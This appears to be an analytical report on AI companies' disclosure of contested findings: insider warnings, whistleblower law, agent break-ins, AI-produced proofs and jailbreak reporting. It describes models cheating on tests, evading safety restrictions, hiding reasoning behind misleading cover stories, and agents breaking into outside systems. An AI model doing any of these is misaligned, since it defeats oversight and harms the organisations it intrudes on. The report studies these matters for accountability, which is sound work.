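The sources gave two main technical reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model may find ways to cheat, including getting around safety restrictions if that raises its score. Second, researchers monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write out before acting. Sources said the most advanced models were showing less of this reasoning, hiding it entirely or producing a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it.

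Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems, while others thought companies should stop training new models. People at the companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The headline, about models "too powerful to ever release", is therefore stronger than the views Mills describes.

Two dozen sources are much better than one, because the reporter is less likely to be relying on a lone enthusiast. But readers can't tell from the article how many of the sources currently work at either company, how many saw the tests themselves, or how many heard about them from the same few colleagues. Worried people are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter.

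The claims are easier to assess separately. Outsiders can partly check that the unreleased models are powerful by examining what they produce. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other results. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without access to the system that produced it.

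Named sources also support the claim that models are becoming harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues wrote in October that "the monitorability of frontier models is degrading", and quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the trend was negative. Koch reports that OpenAI itself called Astra harder to monitor in its paper on the system. On this point, the anonymous sources mostly add urgency to something the company had already acknowledged.

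The claim that some models are nearly impossible to control is the most important one, and it has the least public evidence behind it. Mills's article doesn't identify the models or describe any test in detail. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a model gets around a restriction once in 10,000 attempts, in an environment designed to encourage this, or every week during ordinary work. In either case, a tired researcher might tell a reporter that the model was impossible to control. The earlier Hugging Face break-in shows that unreleased models can cause trouble, but it doesn't show how the newest ones behave.

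Neither company's response resolves this. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security. As quoted, neither company denied that its models were hard to control or gave any figures. Perhaps they could not deny it, or they may have thought that arguing about particular tests would reveal too much.

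The report could be costly even if it was wrong. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price for the first time that morning in premarket trading. The timing doesn't prove that the article caused the fall, but investors, like everyone else, had only descriptions of the models to go on.

The sources provided no data, which is understandable because internal test results could have identified whoever leaked them and might have helped attackers. OpenAI had also just dismissed three people over sensitive information. If employees think speaking anonymously to reporters is slightly less dangerous than speaking to outside testers, the public will hear more claims that nobody can check. No evidence shows that this is why Mills's sources came forward, but a company that wants fewer alarming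 leaks has a good reason to make it safe for employees to speak to independent testers.

### What a legislator could do with the report

An ordinary reader can do little with the Axios report except ask their representatives to find out more. The model hasn't been released, so they can't choose to avoid it, and they have no basis for deciding which anonymous researcher is right.

Legislators can ask for the missing details, such as which model the sources meant, what task it was doing, how many times the company ran the test and how often the model broke its limits. They could also ask whether the company's monitors caught the breaches, whether an independent group repeated the test, and whether staff are still using the model. The company could answer these questions without publishing its code or explaining how to defeat its safeguards, and a committee could hear the most sensitive parts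 in private.

Letters alone may not be enough to get companies to disclose information. After Rep. Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about security lapses in August, his office complained that both companies had provided some information but neither had been as transparent as the letter demanded (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI, for example, had not released the logs he wanted.

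Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. They will gain the power to subpoena, or legally compel, evidence and testimony when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Casar said in response to the Axios report that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. Sworn testimony would improve on anonymous quotation because a committee can ask follow-up questions and check a witness's answers against documents.

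New disclosure rules may also come. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would expand reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones. It would cover some of the internal uses that concerned Stix and colleagues. But her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and companies are making decisions about the models in the meantime.

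### What an insider may say, and to whom

An insider who can't persuade the company to test a claim has to work out who else may lawfully hear it. Confidentiality agreements usually still apply unless a law overrides them, and such laws cover AI workers only in some situations.

The best-known attempt to change this began with OpenAI's departure agreements. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid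 effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

The letter's signatories asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns. They would give staff an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first use a private channel if an adequate one exists, and should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily.

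The fourth principle is unusually generous because it covers statements to the press. But it is a request to companies and has no legal force. Someone must also decide when the other processes have failed, and an employee and a manager are likely to disagree about that.

In July 2024, the Washington Post revealed a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers alleging that the company had used illegally restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Senator Chuck Grassley then asked Altman to show that employees could take concerns to federal regulators without penalty, as reported in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

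California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, legally protects AI company employees who report serious dangers, if their job includes assessing or managing serious safety risks. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but not to a newspaper.

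Reasonable cause is a useful standard for someone with a contested finding because it requires only evidence that would lead a sensible person to the same belief, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The wording of the claim matters. An insider who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would escape its controls may not have reasonable cause to believe that it *will* escape, but they could argue that a 20% chance of losing control of a powerful model is itself a substantial danger. A record of the tests they saw, with dates and numbers, would help them far more than a strong feeling.

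In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. It also covers public statements, including those made through the press, but usually only if the person first reported the breach to the authorities and received no appropriate response in time. They need not have told their employer beforehand. They may go public at once if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve little. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of its own rules. The directive doesn't cover a worrying finding that involves no breach of the law, but an employee may not know at first whether a finding involves one.

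The United States has no federal law of this kind for AI workers. Sayidali and colleagues explain that protections for private-sector employees generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing, which most AI safety warnings don't involve. State laws, except New York's, mostly protect reports of legal violations. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect some of the remaining warnings, those about "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues campaign for such protections, but they fairly point out that this threshold is lower than California's and better suited to risks that nobody fully understands.

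As Grassley introduced it, the bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and people inside the company with the authority to act, but not reports to journalists. Grassley tried to pass it quickly through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, but it had still not passed on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that in July the Senate didn't get enough votes to begin debating that bill. If the whistleblower bill doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

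Legal protection may also be hard to use. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. An employee in such a dispute may have to show the employer's real motive, and the employer holds most of the documents.

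None of these laws would clearly have protected Lemoine when he told the Post that LaMDA was sentient. He went to a newspaper, and his main claim was about the welfare of a machine, not a danger to the public or a breach of the law. An employee today who suspected that an unreleased model could evade its monitors would be better protected. In California, if the danger was grave enough and their job covered such risks, the law would protect them for telling the attorney general while they were still unsure.

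But the attorney general's office probably can't test the model, whereas METR or Apollo might be able to. Both are private organisations, so neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to them. An employee who contacts one of them without the company's permission has to rely on the company's goodwill, even if they only want an independent check of the claim before the public hears it.

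## What happened when AI companies disclosed early or late?

During 2026, AI companies repeatedly had to decide when to disclose their findings. Some findings concerned risk, such as agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) breaking into other organisations' computers. Others were claims that an unreleased model had solved a famous mathematical problem or found a weakness in encryption. Outsiders confirmed the biggest mathematical claim within about a day, but they mostly had to wait for a company to tell them what had happened in the incidents.

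### How long the incidents took to come out

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | Who disclosed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use from 24 February | By April | Anthropic, in April, before general release |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Anthropic models' break-ins at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
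| Access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | The US government heard on 10 September |
| Google incident | May | By September | Google confirmed it in September |

A company that discloses late may have kept quiet or may not have noticed anything. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in four days earlier. It could do so without OpenAI's help because a break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, but it could not tell from those traces why the agents had attacked.

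That explanation took longer. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, 37 days after tracing the attack, and independent reports, including one from METR, came out the same day. Outsiders could then question what the reports said. Five weeks is not excessive for a careful investigation, but other companies running similar tests could have used a short warning in July to look for the same problem in their own systems.

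On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, dating back to April, in which its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's notice. That notice may have prompted Anthropic to search its old records and find the incidents, though the timing alone does not prove it.

Among the cases with exact dates for both the incident and its disclosure, the Medicare case had the longest delay. An AI system gained access to a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June, and the government learned of it 12 weeks later. The portal's operator needed to know much sooner than the public, because only the operator could check for damage and fix the security flaw. The delay could mean that the company failed to detect the incident or, more seriously, that it knew and was not honest about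 it. It is also unclear which explanation applies to Google, which confirmed in September an incident from May.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview one to two months after it began using the model internally, without making it available to most people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then examined it. This is the best arrangement in the table for a contested finding about a model's abilities, because people heard early and someone other than the developer tested the model. It still depended on Anthropic's willingness to give the institute access.

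These cases aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies disclose late. They became known because a victim noticed, a company spoke or somebody asked. Findings that companies never disclosed are missing. Some of those may be alarming results that private testing showed to be mistaken, which would support waiting for verification. Others may be serious incidents that a company hid or never detected, which would support speaking early. Without knowing how many of each there are, we can't calculate how well either policy works.

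### Why outsiders can check a proof

A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so its validity doesn't depend on whether a mathematician, an unreleased model or a known liar wrote it.

Most of the proofs AI companies published in 2026 were too long or strange for people to check quickly by reading. Many therefore came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why this is less circular than having one computer check another's work. AI models are statistical, while the kernel follows strict rules. Programmers have also written separate versions of the kernel in different languages, and these are unlikely to share the same bug.

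A claim about a model's behaviour concerns what the model would do in many situations, including ones nobody has tried. A genuine transcript of an AI agent escaping its restrictions would prove only that it happened once. To find out how often it happens, somebody has to run the right version of the model under realistic conditions.

They may also have to run it many times, whereas Lean needs to accept a proof only once. Suppose a model escapes its restrictions once in 10,000 attempts. A tester would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an escape. If none occurred, the tester could conclude only that the rate was probably below one in 10,000, and only for situations like those in the test.

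The mathematical and cryptographic claims of late 2026 had reached the following stages by early December.

| Claim | When the company had it | When the public heard | Outside checking | What the outside response changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem (fluid flow) | By 8 September | 8 September, from OpenAI | Lean proof available, but the paper doesn't match it | OpenAI brought in outside experts for some later results |
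| 722 manuscripts | By 6 October | 6 October, from OpenAI | Some have machine-checked proofs; experts expect the reading to take years | Mathematicians objected to bulk release with little explanation |
| Yang–Mills theory (particle physics) | By 26 October | 26 October, from OpenAI | Lean code later released and validated; critics dispute what it proves | Others began writing public explanations |
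| Riemann hypothesis (prime numbers) | 15 November | 20 November, from an Anthropic mathematician | Several independent checkers accept it | Mathematicians began writing a readable account |
| Lattice encryption | By 16 November | 30 November, from Anthropic, after rumours | Cryptographers' initial assessment; main claims also in Lean | Experts advised keeping the new standards but preparing alternatives |

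### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½, apart from the well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers. A zero is an input for which the function equals zero. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it tightly constrains how the prime numbers are spread along the number line.

Anthropic had published a smaller result in this area on 10 August. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians had validated the work, two outside experts had examined the paper at short notice, and the company released a Lean proof. This is roughly the amount of checking one would hope for when a company has no reason to hurry.

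WFTV's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, finished late on Sunday 15 November and messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce the full claim. He published it on Friday 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut raised $81 billion. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes his note at length, including the line "The precise timing is horrible." He said there had been "a constraint to respect", presumably connected with the share sale.

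Anthropic held a contested finding for five days, from Sunday to Friday, apparently for reasons unrelated to verification. The delay seems to have done little harm. Investors had a decision to make that week, but the news would more likely have attracted buyers than deterred them. Mathematicians faced no deadline that week on the problem, which had been open for 167 years.

Alpöge wrote only that he believed he had a proof. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that his announcement did not name the version of Claude he had used. Readers didn't need to know the version to check the proof, because he released about 17 million lines of Lean that anyone could download.

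Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, posted results the same day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland reported that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof, one in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland also reported that some checks were still running and that two older checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one of its constructions. The post included instructions for repeating the work on a machine with about 100 GB of memory.

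On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checkers accepted every step, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

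Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. A sceptic might reasonably dislike having Anthropic's software help check Anthropic's result, but nobody has to trust Claude's report of what happened. The kernels are ordinary programs, the files and logs are public, and other people obtained the same results.

The proof is therefore verified in the most important sense, though hardly anyone understands it yet. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) links to his 265-page draft guide, which reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements in conventional mathematical language but does not prove them outright. He also describes a much shorter Lean proof that people at Anthropic posted on 25 November. Its compact edition is about 76,000 lines long, and the proof had passed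 all the checks by the next day.

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said in a story carried by WFTV that he did not yet understand the argument but thought there was a very good chance it would satisfy him. James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain" it was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Before the Clay Mathematics Institute awards its $1 million prize for the problem, it requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times.

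In the simple model of disclosure, this claim can be tested in about a day, and the test is almost certain to confirm it if it is true. Publishing before verification then does very little harm, because a false claim would soon have been found out. Alpöge also published the means of checking the claim along with it, which OpenAI had failed to do with its Erdős announcement in 2025.

### Proofs that did not match the announcement

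OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations was harder to settle, even though it also had a Lean proof. The equations describe how fluids move. The prize question is whether, under certain conditions, they always have smooth solutions or can break down. OpenAI claimed its model had found a breakdown, in which part of the fluid reaches infinite speed.

OpenAI told reporters on 8 September that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted the press call with the machine-checkable proofs that rival mathematicians had already published. The first news stories had to rely on OpenAI's word, but according to *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company released a 166-page proof and Lean code the same day.

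On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study finding that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the problem is probably not fatal. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. People who read the paper to learn why the theorem is true may have studied a different argument from the one the computer checked.

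Mathematicians also disagree about how much the theorem settles. In OpenAI's theorem, the fluid breaks down while an external force acts on it. IT之家 explains that the prize's wording allows this, but many researchers care more about whether a fluid can break down without such a force. In mid-October, The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reported that mathematicians still disagreed about whether OpenAI had solved the problem. People have to decide whether the theorem answers the intended question, because the Lean kernel can only confirm that it follows from its assumptions.

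Outsiders could not check other parts of the announcement at all. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked on a related approach, partly using OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and suggested that their work might have influenced the company's result. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating among mathematicians before the announcement. OpenAI denied all the allegations, and on 10 September it said it had investigated and found that Buckmaster's recent Codex prompts could not have affected the research, even through training.

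That may be true, but only OpenAI has the records needed to check it. The same is true of the company's account of its method. OpenAI said about 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, but Noam Brown, one of its researchers, guessed that using many agents together contributed less than 10% to the success. He said the company had not made a thorough comparison because running one would be expensive.

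*AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter on 11 September. They accused AI companies of putting competitive speed ahead of verifying results, giving credit and passing on understanding.

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Some had machine-checked proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that the others could contain errors. IT之家 put the number of results at about 400 and reported that mathematicians expected to need years to digest them. Disclosing results this early doesn't help much if nobody has time to check them. Even a proof that anyone could verify may go unread among hundreds of manuscripts, just as most preprints get little scrutiny.

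By the time OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, it had started asking outsiders how to release them. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, a Czech report, describes a different release process for each. OpenAI put the mathematical result straight online. It also published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain computing problems are, and invited specialists to study it. Two of these specialists, who had helped propose the hypothesis, stressed that taking part did not mean certifying the result, and one said they had signed no confidentiality agreement and were not being paid.

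OpenAI announced the third result, on the physics of Yang–Mills theory, before the proof had been verified. It said that its model had proved the theory exists, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private and gave it to a committee of five physicists. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. While the proof was private, nobody outside the chosen group could raise specific objections to it.

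The committee later released the Lean code with its own validation and assessment. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, then argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's description was "extremely misleading". OpenAI had linked its result to the existence part of a Clay prize problem. But the official problem description explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence proof OpenAI had produced, unless it comes with further results. Arthur Jaffe, a member of the committee, co-wrote that description. Woit is an angry critic and suspects the company of hype, but readers can compare the theorem with the prize description themselves.

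Woit also noted that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write public explanations of it. Keeping the long document private therefore protected very little once the code was out.

### Rumours about encryption

On 30 November Reuters reported, citing three people, that Anthropic planned an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand the quantum computers that may one day break many current methods. That evening Anthropic published four papers, produced with unreleased Claude models. One described a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards for exchanging secret keys and signing documents.

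Both standards depend on problems about *lattices*, which are grids of points in many dimensions. They use *structured* lattices, whose regular algebraic pattern makes the encryption efficient but may also help an attacker. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of independent cryptographers, explains how the attack exploits this pattern. Ignoring less important factors, its running time is

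n^(poly(k) · log n),

where *n* is the size of each structured component, *k* is the number of components and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*.

For a fixed *k*, this grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. In a simplified example, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises 2^n from 2^256 to 2^512, but n^(log₂ n) only from 2^64 to 2^81. Making the components larger would therefore add much less protection against quantum attacks than cryptographers had believed.

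But the standards get stronger by adding components while keeping *n* at 256. This increases *k*, which is in the exponent. The review group estimated that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the weakest versions. Older attacks are much faster, but even they are far beyond practical reach.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. This gave specialists two weeks to look for mistakes and work out the consequences. The review group could therefore publish its assessment on the same day as the papers, so anxious organisations did not have to rely on Anthropic's word that their encryption was safe.

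The finding did not stay secret for the full two weeks. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on Friday 27 November that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming but would not endanger systems in use. On Saturday the Guardian reported that AI companies had findings that might upend the security of the whole internet. The review group launched on Sunday, and an Anthropic security engineer set off more speculation by posting a link to its website, then had to explain that his post was not an announcement.

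According to The Tech Portal, experts who spoke to CNN thought the silence had frightened internet users and company boards unnecessarily. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had a draft, tried to calm people on Monday by saying he did not think the result affected major cryptocurrencies. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes him complaining the next day about an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and asking why "random folks like me" had been left to provide the reassurance.

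Kobeissi has a point. Anthropic had good reasons to keep the papers back while specialists read them, but once the rumours started it could have said, without publishing the attack, that no deployed system was at risk. Instead, for a few days the public heard the alarming news without the fact that made it much less alarming. Members of Congress were responding to the rumours too. Hours before the papers appeared, two members of the House asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

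Publication mostly strengthened officials' existing advice. The review group and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption and to build systems that let them switch encryption methods quickly. The group also recommended standardising more alternatives, even if they are less efficient. On 2 December eight companies backed US government guidance to speed up the move, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

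Checking of the attack is less advanced than for the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic published a Lean version of the main claims, as Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports in Slovak. But Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a post on a personal blog, cautions that a correct formal proof may not match every claim in the papers, and links to a list of departures in Anthropic's files. The review group calls its assessment initial, and it used AI models to help estimate the computing resources the attack would need. Nobody can try the attack on a real machine either, as Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, said in a Wall Street Journal interview cited in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

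Anthropic's most reassuring statement, that it tried and failed to extend the attack into a practical threat, is the hardest to verify. The significance of that failure depends on how capable the unreleased models were, how long they worked and what they tried. The review group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but it doesn't know whether breaking the standards will ever become practical. It asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Cryptographers could then judge how thoroughly Claude had searched for a better attack, and whether its failure to find one was reassuring.

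## What options lie between silence and full publication?

*Staged disclosure* means releasing a finding in steps, to more people or in more detail as verification proceeds. Anthropic did this when it sent its encryption papers to cryptographers two weeks before everyone else. There are several ways to do it, which differ in who hears first and, more importantly, in who can stop further release.

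| Option | Who hears first | When | What they see | Who decides on wider release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | The developer | Soon after someone finds the problem | Full details | The finder, once a deadline passes | The developer may ignore the report or forbid publication |
| Confidential peer review | A small expert panel | Before a paper comes out | Test materials too dangerous to publish | The conference and the authors | It is slow and handles few papers |
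| Embedded evaluators | Outside testers working at the company | During training and internal use | Whatever their agreement covers | The testers, subject to redactions | The company can narrow the agreement |
| Incident report | A regulator | Within days | The company's account | The regulator or the company | The company may not notice the incident |
| Regular report on internal use | Regulators and the public | Every few months | Details in private, a summary in public | The company | Outsiders can't check it |
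| Public safety signal | Everyone | Before anyone knows the cause | A short notice | A public agency | People may take a signal for a conclusion |

### Telling the developer first

In *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and keeps quiet for a limited time while the developer fixes it. Software researchers have worked this way for decades. Since 1988 the organisation CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, contacted the affected companies and published advisories once fixes were ready. The finder traditionally waited a few months, so no company could hide a flaw forever. In the simple model of disclosure, this deadline limits T, the time spent waiting.

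The system works much less well for *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting around an AI model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, explain that OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company must first accept the researcher, who signs a nondisclosure agreement and submits the jailbreak for grading against criteria that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing a jailbreak without its consent, even after the company has fixed it. Under an agreement like this, researchers still report privately but lose the deadline that puts pressure on the developer.

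Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies prefer not to answer because a written record of a danger could help somebody sue them for negligence.

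Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. This disagreement matters because an embargo makes sense only if the developer can fix the problem during the embargo. Both writers look for jailbreaks or run organisations that do, so they would benefit from better terms, but anyone can check their account against the programmes' published rules.

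Anthropic has offered looser terms. After the US government reportedly caused access to Claude Fable 5 to be suspended over its cyber capabilities, the company opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks that requires no NDA. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

Even with fair terms, a deadline is a weaker threat for a jailbreak than for an ordinary software bug. If a researcher publishes an unfixed bug, users can at least switch the program off. People can't protect themselves that way from a stranger who uses a jailbreak to plan an attack, so publishing the method may do more harm than the developer's inaction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms after a fix or a set period, but keep the full prompts and harmful answers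 secret.

They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to grade each report, tell all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and publish figures on how long fixes take. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports into CERT/CC's process, though developers don't have to respond to them.

Coordinated disclosure offers little to an employee worried about an unreleased model. The employee has no general right to publish when a deadline passes, and without that right, disclosure amounts to telling a manager. The method also depends on the developer being able to reproduce the problem and fix it. Lemoine told Google first about his concern that its chatbot might be sentient, but this was not a problem Google could patch.

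### Letting a panel see the evidence

Another option is to show the evidence to experts who keep it private and publish only their assessment. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, do this for papers claiming, for example, that an advanced model is below some threshold of danger or that its safeguards are good enough.

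Authors would list each claim and say how much of the evidence they could release. They would publish the test materials if this was safe. Otherwise, a panel of five to seven people would examine the materials in a secure setting and write a public statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the materials supported the claim. Authors who could not show their evidence even in confidence could still mention the claim as background, but not use it to justify releasing a model.

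In the paper's invented example, a company uses 2,400 prompts to test whether a model gives dangerous help with weapons. The panel finds the company's claim adequately supported but lists three gaps. An AI system scored the answers, and in a sample of 200 it disagreed with the majority of human judges about 8% of the time. The test didn't cover the model working as an agent, and nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. Readers never see the prompts, but they learn a lot about how far to trust the result.

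In a pilot, the panel would review at most five papers per conference, spending 40 to 60 hours on each. Few people are qualified, and some have ties to the companies whose work they would review, so panellists would have to step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the previous five years. The proposal's main text limits the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, but an appendix also admits researchers from groups such as METR, which now works inside these companies.

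A company can also avoid the process by publishing on its own website, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their mathematical claims in 2026. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That is probably true of their research papers, but a company that wants to reassure the public quickly will not wait for a conference. An employee also could not use the panel to test an alarming internal result unless the company let them submit a paper about it.

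### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside the company, ideally with nearly the same access to models, records and people as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model start too late. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example, arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work and would like more of it, but its example is good.

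In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic has come closer to providing it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR staff had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors use.

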